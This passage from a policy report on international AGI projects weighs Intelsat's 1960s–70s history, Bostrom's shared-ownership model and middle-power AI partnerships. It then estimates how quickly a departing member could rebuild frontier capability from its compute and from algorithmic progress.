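MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today. He expects governments to behave very differently if they believe superintelligence is near and they could lose all power to whoever builds it first. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the project asks little of the United States and would still let it control most of what happens. This is fair for ordinary decisions, but the United States would also have to place half of the compute abroad and let foreign leaders switch off the other half, which is a lot to ask of the country with the best solo option.

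### The bargain of 1964

The original Intelsat is the main evidence that the United States might accept such a deal. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill describe its early history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had a large technical lead and could have built a satellite system alone. It committed to an international one before consulting its partners, mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a private system owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mostly rich countries. The United States also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies.

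Threats played little part in the satellite negotiations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized their technology was not good enough and settled for the best terms they could get. This counts against relying on an "Airbus for AGI" as an opening threat. But Hadshar and MacAskill point out that the allies are in a stronger position now, because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain and did not depend on them for satellite technology.

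The interim agreements of 1964 tied votes to expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent as new members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some decisions, such as those on budgets, contracts and launches, the additional 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. MacAskill's version would give the allies somewhat more blocking power, since the United States would need another 14.7 percent of the votes instead of 12.5 or 8.5 percent.

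The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and gradually took management of the system away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. The interim agreements had ruled out separate regional systems, but the new ones allowed them under certain conditions.

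### Launches as a hold on the members

In the 1960s, Europe needed American rockets to launch a satellite system of its own, because no others were available to the allies. American officials saw that they could use this dependence to protect Intelsat. In *INTELSAT Conference*, a 1968 White House memo, the director of the Office of Telecommunications Management called launch services the one area where the country could do so. He wanted the United States to refuse to launch any communications satellite whose use would be inconsistent with Intelsat's objectives.

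He was thinking partly of Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to build. Both countries were founding members of Intelsat. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to build up their own industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain influence over how it was run. They called the project experimental, but French officials indicated that they hoped it would lead to a working regional system.

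The policy also had to apply to everyone. Canada wanted an American launch for a domestic satellite, and a staff member in the same White House office warned against making an exception. O'Malley's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968) argues that if the United States launched a Canadian system outside Intelsat, it could not refuse the Europeans. An AGI project would have a similar problem if the United States approved its own frontier training runs while expecting the other members to keep to the ban.

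Symphonie improved Europe's bargaining position before it flew. By December 1970, Intelsat's members had broadly agreed to allow regional systems if they were technically compatible and would not cause "significant economic harm" to the global system. The CIA attributed this to pressure from Symphonie's backers, other West European countries and Japan. Companies outside the United States had received no contracts for the first generation of Intelsat satellites, but they were to receive between 28 and 37 percent for the fourth. The Europeans gained more with a half-built satellite than they had in 1964 with only the idea of a rival, which suggests that allies should start funding an "Airbus for AGI" before they threaten to build one.

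The United States then tried to keep its hold over launches. In early 1971, Johnson told Comsat's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the United States preferred that Europe spend its rocket money on NASA's post-Apollo program. Europe would give up an independent launch capability and rely on American rockets. In this report's terms, this was an attempt at depletion, with guaranteed launches as compensation.

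The guarantee was weak. The United States had first offered to launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against the satellite. Johnson's letter narrowed the offer by requiring the satellite's backers to win two-thirds of the votes in Intelsat's assembly. If half the members supported a satellite, the United States might have launched it under the first offer but would not have had to under the second. Johnson told Comsat that there was only a remote chance of a two-thirds majority if the United States was opposed. Europe would therefore have given up its own rocket in exchange for launches that the United States could probably withhold.

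By September 1971, the United States had stopped making launches conditional on European participation in its space program. The White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) extended launch assurances to all countries. It offered paid launches for peaceful satellites that were consistent with international arrangements, which for communications satellites still meant Intelsat's rules.

Symphonie became the test case because Europa II, the European rocket meant to launch it, failed its test flight in November 1971 and was cancelled in 1973. France and West Germany turned to NASA. The Treaties and Other International Acts Series' *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974) records the exchange of notes that settled the terms of the launch in June 1974. The two countries confirmed that the satellites were experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if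 they ever put them into regular service. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* describes this as an American ban on commercial use, which is a little too strong, since Intelsat could in principle have approved it.

### Once Europe had its own rocket

Dependence on American launchers clearly limited what members could do outside Intelsat, but it is much less clear that this kept them in. Symphonie was late for other reasons too. The CIA reported in 1970 that the planned first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, partly because France and West Germany insisted on dividing the contracts equally. The cost had also risen from $40 million to almost $130 million. Even with a reliable European rocket, the two countries would have had only two experimental satellites with limited capacity, which could not have replaced a global network.

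The end of that dependence is a better test. European governments agreed in 1973 to build a new rocket, Ariane, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates the first commercial launch company, Arianespace, to March 1980. Europe therefore took about seven years from the decision to recover. France had long wanted an independent rocket, but the American conditions helped its case. Airbus quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, as saying that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane, so that Europe would not have to rely on others to launch its satellites. The conditions thus contributed to the kind of rival system they were meant to prevent, and the United States could no longer stop it.

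The Europeans did build rival systems, but there was no mass departure from Intelsat. An agreement published by the Dutch government in Officiële bekendmakingen (1975) aimed to carry part of Europe's internal telecommunications traffic by satellite from 1980, and Eutelsat and other regional systems were competing with Intelsat in the 1980s. Intelsat had 77 members in 1970, 114 by the count in Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, and more than 135 by 1995. The treaty body that remained after Intelsat was privatized in 2001 still has 149 member states, according to ITSO (2026), but it no longer runs satellites, so its membership is little evidence of whether a pool can hold its members together.

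Members were also legally free to leave INTELSAT. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) records that the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, withdrew in 1976 with three months' notice.

A likelier explanation is that members had no need to leave. Under the definitive agreements, each member's investment share followed its use of the system, so a country could move some of its traffic to a regional satellite, invest less in Intelsat and keep its seat. It would still want Intelsat for calls to the rest of the world, and the network became more useful to each member as more countries used it. The United States eventually used the same freedom. A document reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, describes American plans for separate international satellite systems, with limits on their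 services to protect Intelsat from significant economic harm.

An AGI project could not be as relaxed about rivals as Intelsat was, because a member that built its own frontier program would defeat the purpose of the ban even if it never formally left. Intelsat was also worth keeping alongside a rival because a satellite network that reaches only one country is of little use for international calls. A powerful AI system, by contrast, could be very valuable to a country that shared it with nobody. Intelsat's stable membership is therefore weak evidence that states would stay in an AGI project once they could build AGI themselves.

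Waiting to renegotiate could also be riskier for partners in an AGI project. In 1964, both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. MacAskill's treaty would be interim too, with final terms due within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first. But if the United States were stronger by then, because it had more of the compute, the engineers and the industries that AGI made possible, the promise of new talks would be worth little to its partners. They would do better to insist on their final voting rights in the first treaty, while the United States still needed their chips and machines.

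## The case for leaving members their own capacity

MAGIC and the American-led project that MacAskill proposed for Forethought would both restrict frontier training outside the joint project. Under other, much less demanding proposals, states would buy shares in AI companies, fund a common laboratory or pool some of their computers, while most of their own researchers and data centers carried on as before. A government gives up little by joining on such terms, so the entry condition is easier to meet, but the government also keeps most of what it would need to leave.

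### Shares in an AGI company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to one or more companies and open their shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. He calls this roughly the status quo, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and most of the chip industry. He would also encourage foreign states to invest, strengthen the companies' internal governance and give the host government as much as possible to lose by seizing them. He says he is not strongly convinced of the idea and mainly wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

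In one version, a single American company issues three classes of shares that pay the same profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two, which would give governments a reason to sign. A single country might own up to 20 percent.

A foreign government would therefore have a vote and a claim on profits. It could also regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centers on its territory. As a technical safeguard, Bostrom also suggests that American data centers should need regular signed messages from a minimum number of countries to keep running. Two-thirds of the countries could then halt the work together, but no country could halt it alone.

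He hopes that shares would make rival states less eager to race, though he does not present them as a way to hold a coalition together. In an example with invented numbers, shares make racing less attractive but still worthwhile. Suppose that winning the race to AGI is worth 1,000, and that a rival state that spends 50 on its own program has a 10 percent chance of beating the company. Without shares, the program is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 50, or 50. If the state owns 20 percent of the company, it collects 200 by staying out of the race. If it races, it can expect 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200 − 50, or 230, so it still gains 30.

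The state would have to own half of the company before racing stopped being worthwhile. A 20 percent stake changes the decision only if the solo program was already barely worthwhile, which in this example means a cost between 80 and 100. This is because a state can start its own program and keep its shares, so it gives up only the profits the company would lose if the state won.

Bostrom similarly says that shareholdings are certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their AI programs, though they might reduce their urgency or scale. He also thinks the United States might refuse to sell its most capable systems abroad. A country such as China could then have good reason to build its own AI, even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, because dividends do not make up for a military disadvantage.

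### Why Bostrom prefers a company

Bostrom argues against a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI largely because governments might not be able to set one up in time. Negotiating a treaty can take years, whereas the companies, stock exchanges and courts his model relies on already exist. AI companies would probably resist an international body that took over their work or reduced them to contractors. Under his model they would keep their businesses, and private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds would provide much of the money. He also thinks a laboratory with staff from many countries would find it very hard to keep its models secret, whereas CERN does not need to keep its physics secret.

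Shareholders may also have better legal protection than treaty partners. In American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other parties have no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue under it. Bostrom concedes that this protection is limited, since emergency laws have let the government freeze or seize foreign assets.

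Property law protects an investment better than it protects access to the product. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Allied countries lost access as a side effect. A foreign government that owned shares in the developer would have kept them, but it could not have used the model in its hospitals or army.

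Like a shared company, a joint project modeled on CERN or Intelsat would not by itself stop members from running rival programs. That would take a binding ban, and Bostrom argues that if states ever became willing to accept one, they might also accept it alongside a shared company. He admits that they might be more willing to close their own programs for an official joint project than for an American corporation, which would also pay most of its taxes to the United States.

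Bostrom's model leaves national capacity alone only if there are several companies. With a single company, the United States could deny licenses to all other developers, press foreign governments to ban competing projects, and use its influence over chip supplies to slow any that remain. Foreign shareholders would then lose much of their solo option, while the company would stay under American law. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

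### Research bodies without a ban

CERN builds particle accelerators that few of its members could afford alone, and the members keep their own physics laboratories. A "CERN for AI" could work the same way, but writers use the phrase for very different institutions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the existing visions into five concepts and proposes judging their value with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers competitors, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

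Whether a joint project reduces national capacity depends on what members must hand over or stop doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several projects that need not take any capacity away. One would run a large computing cluster for any big AI research project, and its members might also share the cost of chip factories. Another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A third would study how to understand and control AI systems. CFG, a European think tank, wants a large European effort to make frontier AI safe and reduce the continent's dependence on foreign companies. States could join any of these and keep training their own models, perhaps with better researchers than before.

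In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the same label for merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. A complete merger would remove solo options much as MAGIC would, because a departing member would have no separate national effort to return to.

A research body that requires its members to give up nothing should have little trouble keeping them. A state that left would lose access to the shared cluster and regain nothing. But the same state could stay in the body and race for AGI at home, so the body's stability is little evidence that it restrains anyone.

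### Building what no member could build alone

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have substantial money, talent or industry. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, calls them "AI bridge powers" and argues that they could produce frontier models together. The partnership it proposes resembles the "Airbus for AGI" that MacAskill lists as a possible threat against the United States. Public AI (2025) promotes a similar multilateral laboratory as an "Airbus for AI".

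These proposals would give members an option none of them has now. In the computing clusters that the research group Epoch AI tracked in October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7 percent of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of global AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent.

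The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, so that enough leading researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would get access to the models in return. National data centers could take part in some of the training remotely. The blueprint mentions a French-British collaboration on federated learning, in which centers train a model together while each keeps control of its own data and machines.

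On talent, Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes people who left for American employers long ago and would have to be tempted back. Citations are also an imperfect measure of who can build a frontier model.

If no member can reach the frontier alone, the partnership has no solo options to remove, and taking members' chips would do little to keep them in the partnership, as with the smaller founders in MacAskill's project. How far this holds depends on what a frontier program costs. The blueprint projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections assume that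 costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year, respectively, and the blueprint warns that they are unreliable. It also cites a forecast that a cluster will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

A large middle power could probably pay for one $20 billion cluster by itself. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it still could not stay at the frontier alone, because it would also need constant research and repeated training runs. They do not expect the partnership to match American spending either. They would have it bet on new methods and more reliable AI, and they cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came fairly close to the frontier for less money. But if cheaper methods worked, they would also make it easier for a single member to continue on its own.

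### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a middle-power project has to follow the methods American laboratories already use, at a similar scale. He considers a new approach too speculative to justify the whole effort, though it might work. He estimates the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
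|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Early compute, rented or taken over from governments | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The largest item would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht says his compute figures could be well off but are probably the right order of magnitude. He thinks no single government could pay for the project, although he compares the bill with special debt packages Germany has taken on. At this price, even the richest members would find it unattractive to go alone.

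The first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but Leicht doubts that they would join reliably while they depend on American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without a full vote. The project would look like a private AI company, with about seven well-paid founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff in several cities. Each member government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company and keep ministers from interfering in its technical work.

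This design would take away some of its members' own capacity. The company would absorb the useful parts of firms such as Mistral and Cohere, buying out roughly half of the sector. It would also take over state supercomputers from the researchers who now use them. Leicht wants these resources because the project needs them quickly, but a member that left would have fewer companies and computers at home than before it joined.

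*The Moonshot* defends its funding terms on the grounds that they would keep the coalition stable. Members would commit most of their funding, talent and infrastructure in advance. They would own equity in the company but could not withdraw it early, so a member that left would lose what it had put in. *The Moonshot* is therefore partly a depletion proposal, since it ties up resources that members would need to work alone, even though they start with little prospect of reaching the frontier that way.

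### Shared funding and national sites

Europe already has a milder form of pooling. Through EuroHPC, the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, each hosted in one country. Abecassis and colleagues mention Jupiter in Germany, with 24,000 graphics chips, and Alice Recoque in France, which was due in 2026. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The blueprint puts the EU's commitments to this infrastructure at over €20 billion.

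The gigafactories would together have half a million chips, about a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. That is still several times what the six smaller G7 economies had in 2025, if each chip is at least as powerful as an H100. Abecassis and colleagues propose coordinating these machines for frontier development. Besides sharing the purchase price, governments would have to agree to run large parts of them as one system and to give up other uses while a model was in training.

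Putting the machines on national soil makes such a program easier to join. Leicht expects some treasuries to insist on local investment, and some governments to want secure data centers at home for national security work. But it raises the value of leaving more for some members than for others. If a coalition trained a model across the five gigafactories and then broke up, a host state could try to keep the chips inside its borders, while a country that had paid without hosting anything would have only a legal claim. With five sites and 27 EU members, many countries would probably have only that claim.

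EuroHPC's survival is weak evidence of how a frontier project would fare. Its members share supercomputers for scientific research, and none could gain a decisive military or economic lead by leaving and taking one with it.

### A separate deal with Washington

For most middle powers, the tempting alternative to a joint project is access to American AI. Of the four strategies the blueprint compares, importing closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google has the lowest upfront cost, but it would leave a country several months behind the frontier and vulnerable to losing access. A government with something to offer might negotiate better terms than an ordinary customer. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain huge data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether Britain would really refuse.

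Pooling chips does not remove this option, because the United States would supply both the chips and the models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a member's share of the project is worth 30, its solo program is worth 5 and an American offer is worth 35. Its exit value is 35, the better of its two alternatives. Taking away all its chips would reduce the value of the solo program from 5 to 0 but leave the exit value at 35. Losing its chips might even make the American offer more attractive, since the member would have more need of someone else's.

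Leicht's rule on contributions helps somewhat more. If the member had paid in 15 and could take that money back, it would get 50 by leaving. Forfeiting the 15 would lower that to 35, which is still above 30. The other members could raise its share, but Washington could then raise its offer. It would also have to win over only one important member, whereas the coalition would have to satisfy every member that might receive an offer.

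The value of a deal depends on whether Washington would honor it. If the American offer in the example would be worth nothing after a cutoff, the member is better off staying unless it thinks the deal has more than about an 86 percent chance of lasting. Another episode like the Fable 5 shutdown could therefore do more to hold the coalition together than taking any member's chips. Leicht similarly suggests that more countries might join after "another Fable episode or two".

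But the United States could also make staying less attractive. Both middle-power projects would run largely on American chips, and Washington could refuse to sell them. If this cut the member's share from 30 to 20, the member would accept the American offer whenever it thought the deal was more than 57 percent likely to last. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to blocked chip sales by restricting exports that American AI depends on, such as Dutch lithography machines and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby Washington to keep selling. He also calls this a very risky bet, since the coalition would be using its best leverage to protect the project instead of to secure access to American models.

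A government could exploit the same rivalry by joining the project to attract a better American offer. France and West Germany got better terms from Intelsat while Symphonie was still unfinished, and a half-built AI project might help its members do the same. That government would benefit, but the project could lose members just as it began to look credible.

Leicht, who wrote the most detailed plan for a middle-power project, thinks that "none of this will happen" under present politics. He recommends that middle powers take their main outside option for now, which is to build leverage, adopt AI effectively and negotiate access with the United States. He would turn to the joint project only if frontier AI proved decisive and Washington proved too unreliable to deal with.

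### When the prize comes near

Supporters of depletion could reply that a coalition whose members keep full capacity is most likely to break up when it is about to succeed. In the example of three states, exit values rose as members learned from each other. Once a project had a frontier model to copy, exit values could rise sharply within a few months while the shares stayed the same. This argument is an inference from the stay rule, though Scher and colleagues have a similar fear that members would stockpile chips before withdrawing.

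Bostrom describes a precedent, although he uses it to show that agreements between governments are fragile. Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War to keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, the United States cut its allies off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. The main plants were on American soil, so the United States could carry on without its partners.

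A single project with a ban on rivals would also lose more from such a departure than a middle-power partnership would. In MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, most of the gains depend on the project's monopoly, which a member would end by leaving and training its own models. Middle powers already face American and Chinese competitors, so they would lose money and influence if a member became another frontier developer, but their partnership could still serve its purpose.

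If the frontier keeps moving, a member would do better to stay even with all its own data centers intact, which is a good answer to the depletion argument. Leicht expects a new frontier model to help for only about three months before competitors overtake it. A member that left with the weights would soon have an outdated model, and would have to fund the next one with fewer partners and train it on fewer chips.

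The answer is weaker if AI systems learn to do most AI research. Abecassis and colleagues expect systems near or above human level to speed up improvements in the rest of the technology. A host state with a million chips could then use its copy of the model to develop a successor, and would need the engineers and partners it had left behind much less.

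## Can states give up compute, talent and know-how?

A solo program needs chips, researchers, knowledge of how to train frontier models and, ideally, a copy of an existing model. Removing the solo option works only if a joint project takes away enough of these resources that a departing government would need years to recover. Governments can move chips abroad or lock them, but they have much less control over where researchers work and what they remember.

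### Chips that belong to companies

Private companies own most of the chips a pool would need. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rented abroad. Abecassis and colleagues give China 15 percent, but their figure comes from a count of large clusters by country, so the two are not directly comparable.

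Frontier AI companies often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Together with Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's AI laboratory, they used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s in December 2025, less than a third of the world total. If the United States pooled only its laboratories' compute, most of its AI chips would stay with other users, and cloud companies could rent many of them to a new national program if the country left the joint project.

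A government could bring these chips into a pool by buying them, requisitioning them or licensing their use. Buying would be very expensive. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company forecasts added up in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is almost one and a half times Leicht's estimate for a middle-power project over four years. Some companies might be willing to sell. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their operations generated, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

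Requisition would also cost money, since the American government has to compensate owners when it takes private property. Cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to customers. Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, reports $664 billion in contracted future revenue, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). A government that took over Oracle's data centers would have to deal with those customers as well as the company's shareholders.

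Licensing is the cheapest method. Owners keep their chips, but the government forbids them to run frontier training for anyone except the joint project. A government could cancel this restriction when it left the project, as it could with MAGIC's orders to cloud companies. Licensing therefore does the least to lower exit value, unless the chips also have locks that other members control.

Even a complete transfer of chips would soon lose much of its effect. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but this is not statistically significant. If the 2.5-fold growth continues and few old chips are retired, total capacity will grow at the same rate. The chips that existed when the project began would then make up 40 percent of the total after one year, 16 percent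 after two and about 6 percent after three. A member that handed over all its chips but kept its usual share of new purchases would, within a year, own one and a half times as much compute as it had given away. The project would therefore need a continuing claim on new chips.

Some members do not fully control the chips on their own territory. Noetra, a government-backed Japanese AI initiative, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Pooling the cluster would probably lower Japan's exit value less than pooling the same number of chips under full Japanese control, because Washington could already make a Japanese solo program difficult.

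### Researchers and automated research

A developer with plenty of chips can still fall behind if it has too few leading researchers. Abecassis and colleagues think this partly explains why Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier. A joint project that gathered the best researchers at a few sites would therefore take valuable talent away from its members' own programs.

It would be hard to keep those researchers from going home, though. Abecassis and colleagues believe that middle powers could "call home" many researchers by offering good salaries, interesting work and a project to believe in. If they are right, a government that left the joint project could recruit from it in the same way.

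AI systems now also do some of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models, supervised by people, to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and their measures are not comparable.

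If these systems improve, a departing member that has no copy of them and no chips to run them will be further behind than one would expect from the number of engineers it can bring home.

Taking a member's chips also makes its researchers less useful to it. AI research requires many experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Engineers who went home to a small cluster could repeat much of what they had learned but would find it harder to discover the next important method.

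This may change if AI systems can improve their own software without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this process can keep accelerating, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite hardware limits. A member that left with a modest cluster and an automated researcher could then be a serious competitor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expects a shortage of compute to slow the process, but calls the evidence for this shaky.

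### What members learn from the pool

In the three-state example, A's exit value rose from 40 to 60 because its researchers learned from B's and C's. One way to measure such learning is by how much compute it saves. AI developers keep finding better methods and training data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

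Suppose a joint project's methods are one year ahead of those available outside, and that this lead cuts the compute needed to train a given model to a sixth. A member that left with those methods could have given up five-sixths of its chips and still train as good a model as an outsider that started with the same number and kept them all. To make members worse off than if they had never joined, the project has to take away more of their ability to train models than its methods add.

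Some of the most valuable knowledge is also easy to pass on. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing modern language models with an older design. If the trend in these experiments holds for much larger training runs, the modern design is over 20,000 times more efficient. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. A researcher could explain either change to a new employer in an afternoon.

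Training data may be easier to keep in the project. Epoch AI thinks that data accounts for much of the recent progress in AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. The project could store its best data under joint control, although anyone who copied the files could use them elsewhere. It could also divide its research into compartments, as MAGIC would, so that no national team learned the whole method. That would probably slow the research, and it would give less advanced states one less reason to join.

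### Leaving with a copy of the model

A member that leaves with a copy of the weights doesn't have to rebuild the project's best model. If it has enough chips to run the copy, its recovery time is close to zero. It can also train the model further and use it to write software and generate training data, so it starts from the same point as its former partners.

The model's outputs are also useful because developers can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, and needed only 3 percent of the compute that BERT's developers had used. Both models are small by today's standards, and the savings may differ at the frontier.

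A member's ministries and companies might use the project's models for years and save millions of answers. After leaving, the member could train its own model on those answers. The project could limit how much each member used the models or what it stored, but members would be joining largely to use the models.

### Recovery time without a copy

Suppose a member leaves without the weights, and it can use only 1 percent of the compute that the project used for its best model. It knows the current methods and keeps up with later improvements. If the project used F units of compute, the member has F/100. If the compute needed for that level of capability falls *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years it is F/*g*^*t*. The member can build an equally capable model once *g*^*t* reaches 100, so its recovery time in years is

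*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

Estimates of *g* vary widely. In 2024, Ho and other colleagues put it at 3, based on data from 2012 to 2023. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues puts it at 6, and Epoch AI's essay gives 10 as a guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method.

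| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to recover with 1% of the compute | Years to recover with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and other colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Each tenfold cut in a member's compute delays the member by the same amount of time. At the sixfold rate, cutting compute from 100 percent to 10 percent of what the project used adds about 15 months, and cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent adds about 15 more.

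The formula assumes that the member gets no new chips. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's total, it would recover in 1.7 years instead of 2.6 at the sixfold rate. Export controls that stopped this growth would therefore give the project about ten more months at the sixfold rate and almost two more years at the threefold rate.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because those in the same family differ in size but share the same training methods. They attributed the rest of the industry's progress to better methods and data. Their estimates of that remaining progress range from about fourfold to about twentyfold a year, depending on the family, and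 the full range of uncertainty is from onefold to fiftyfold. When they looked only at the models that used compute most efficiently, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year.

MIRI instead tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach a fixed level of capability. This measures how quickly others catch up, and catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier. Later developers can learn from an existing model's outputs, and they already know that the level can be reached. MIRI's estimate includes the compute saved by distillation, while Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

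MIRI's method relies on very few models at each level, so its results are erratic. The estimated yearly decline is about twofold at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. Such extremes raise the weighted average to 60 but have much less effect on the median, which is 16. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suggested that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, caused the high figures. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic also noted that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when people use them, which a count of training compute leaves out. Given other evidence, MIRI expects a decline of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

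MIRI's measure seems closer to a departing member's situation, because the member would be catching up by rebuilding something its former partners already have. But the data come from an industry in which companies sell access to their models and often publish their methods or weights. A project with a monopoly could stop most of this selling and publishing, and the research bans that Scher and colleagues propose would further slow progress outside the project. The departing member's rate might then be closer to 3 than to 16, unless its own researchers made up the difference.

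Small programs may also benefit less from new methods. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, the modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than the older one in a very small training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The formula assumes the same rate of improvement at every scale, as do Ho and colleagues. The experiments suggest that methods improve about 2.2-fold a year for large runs, and at that rate recovery would take 5.7 years. This figure depends on extrapolating from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23 FLOP.

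### Catching up with a moving project

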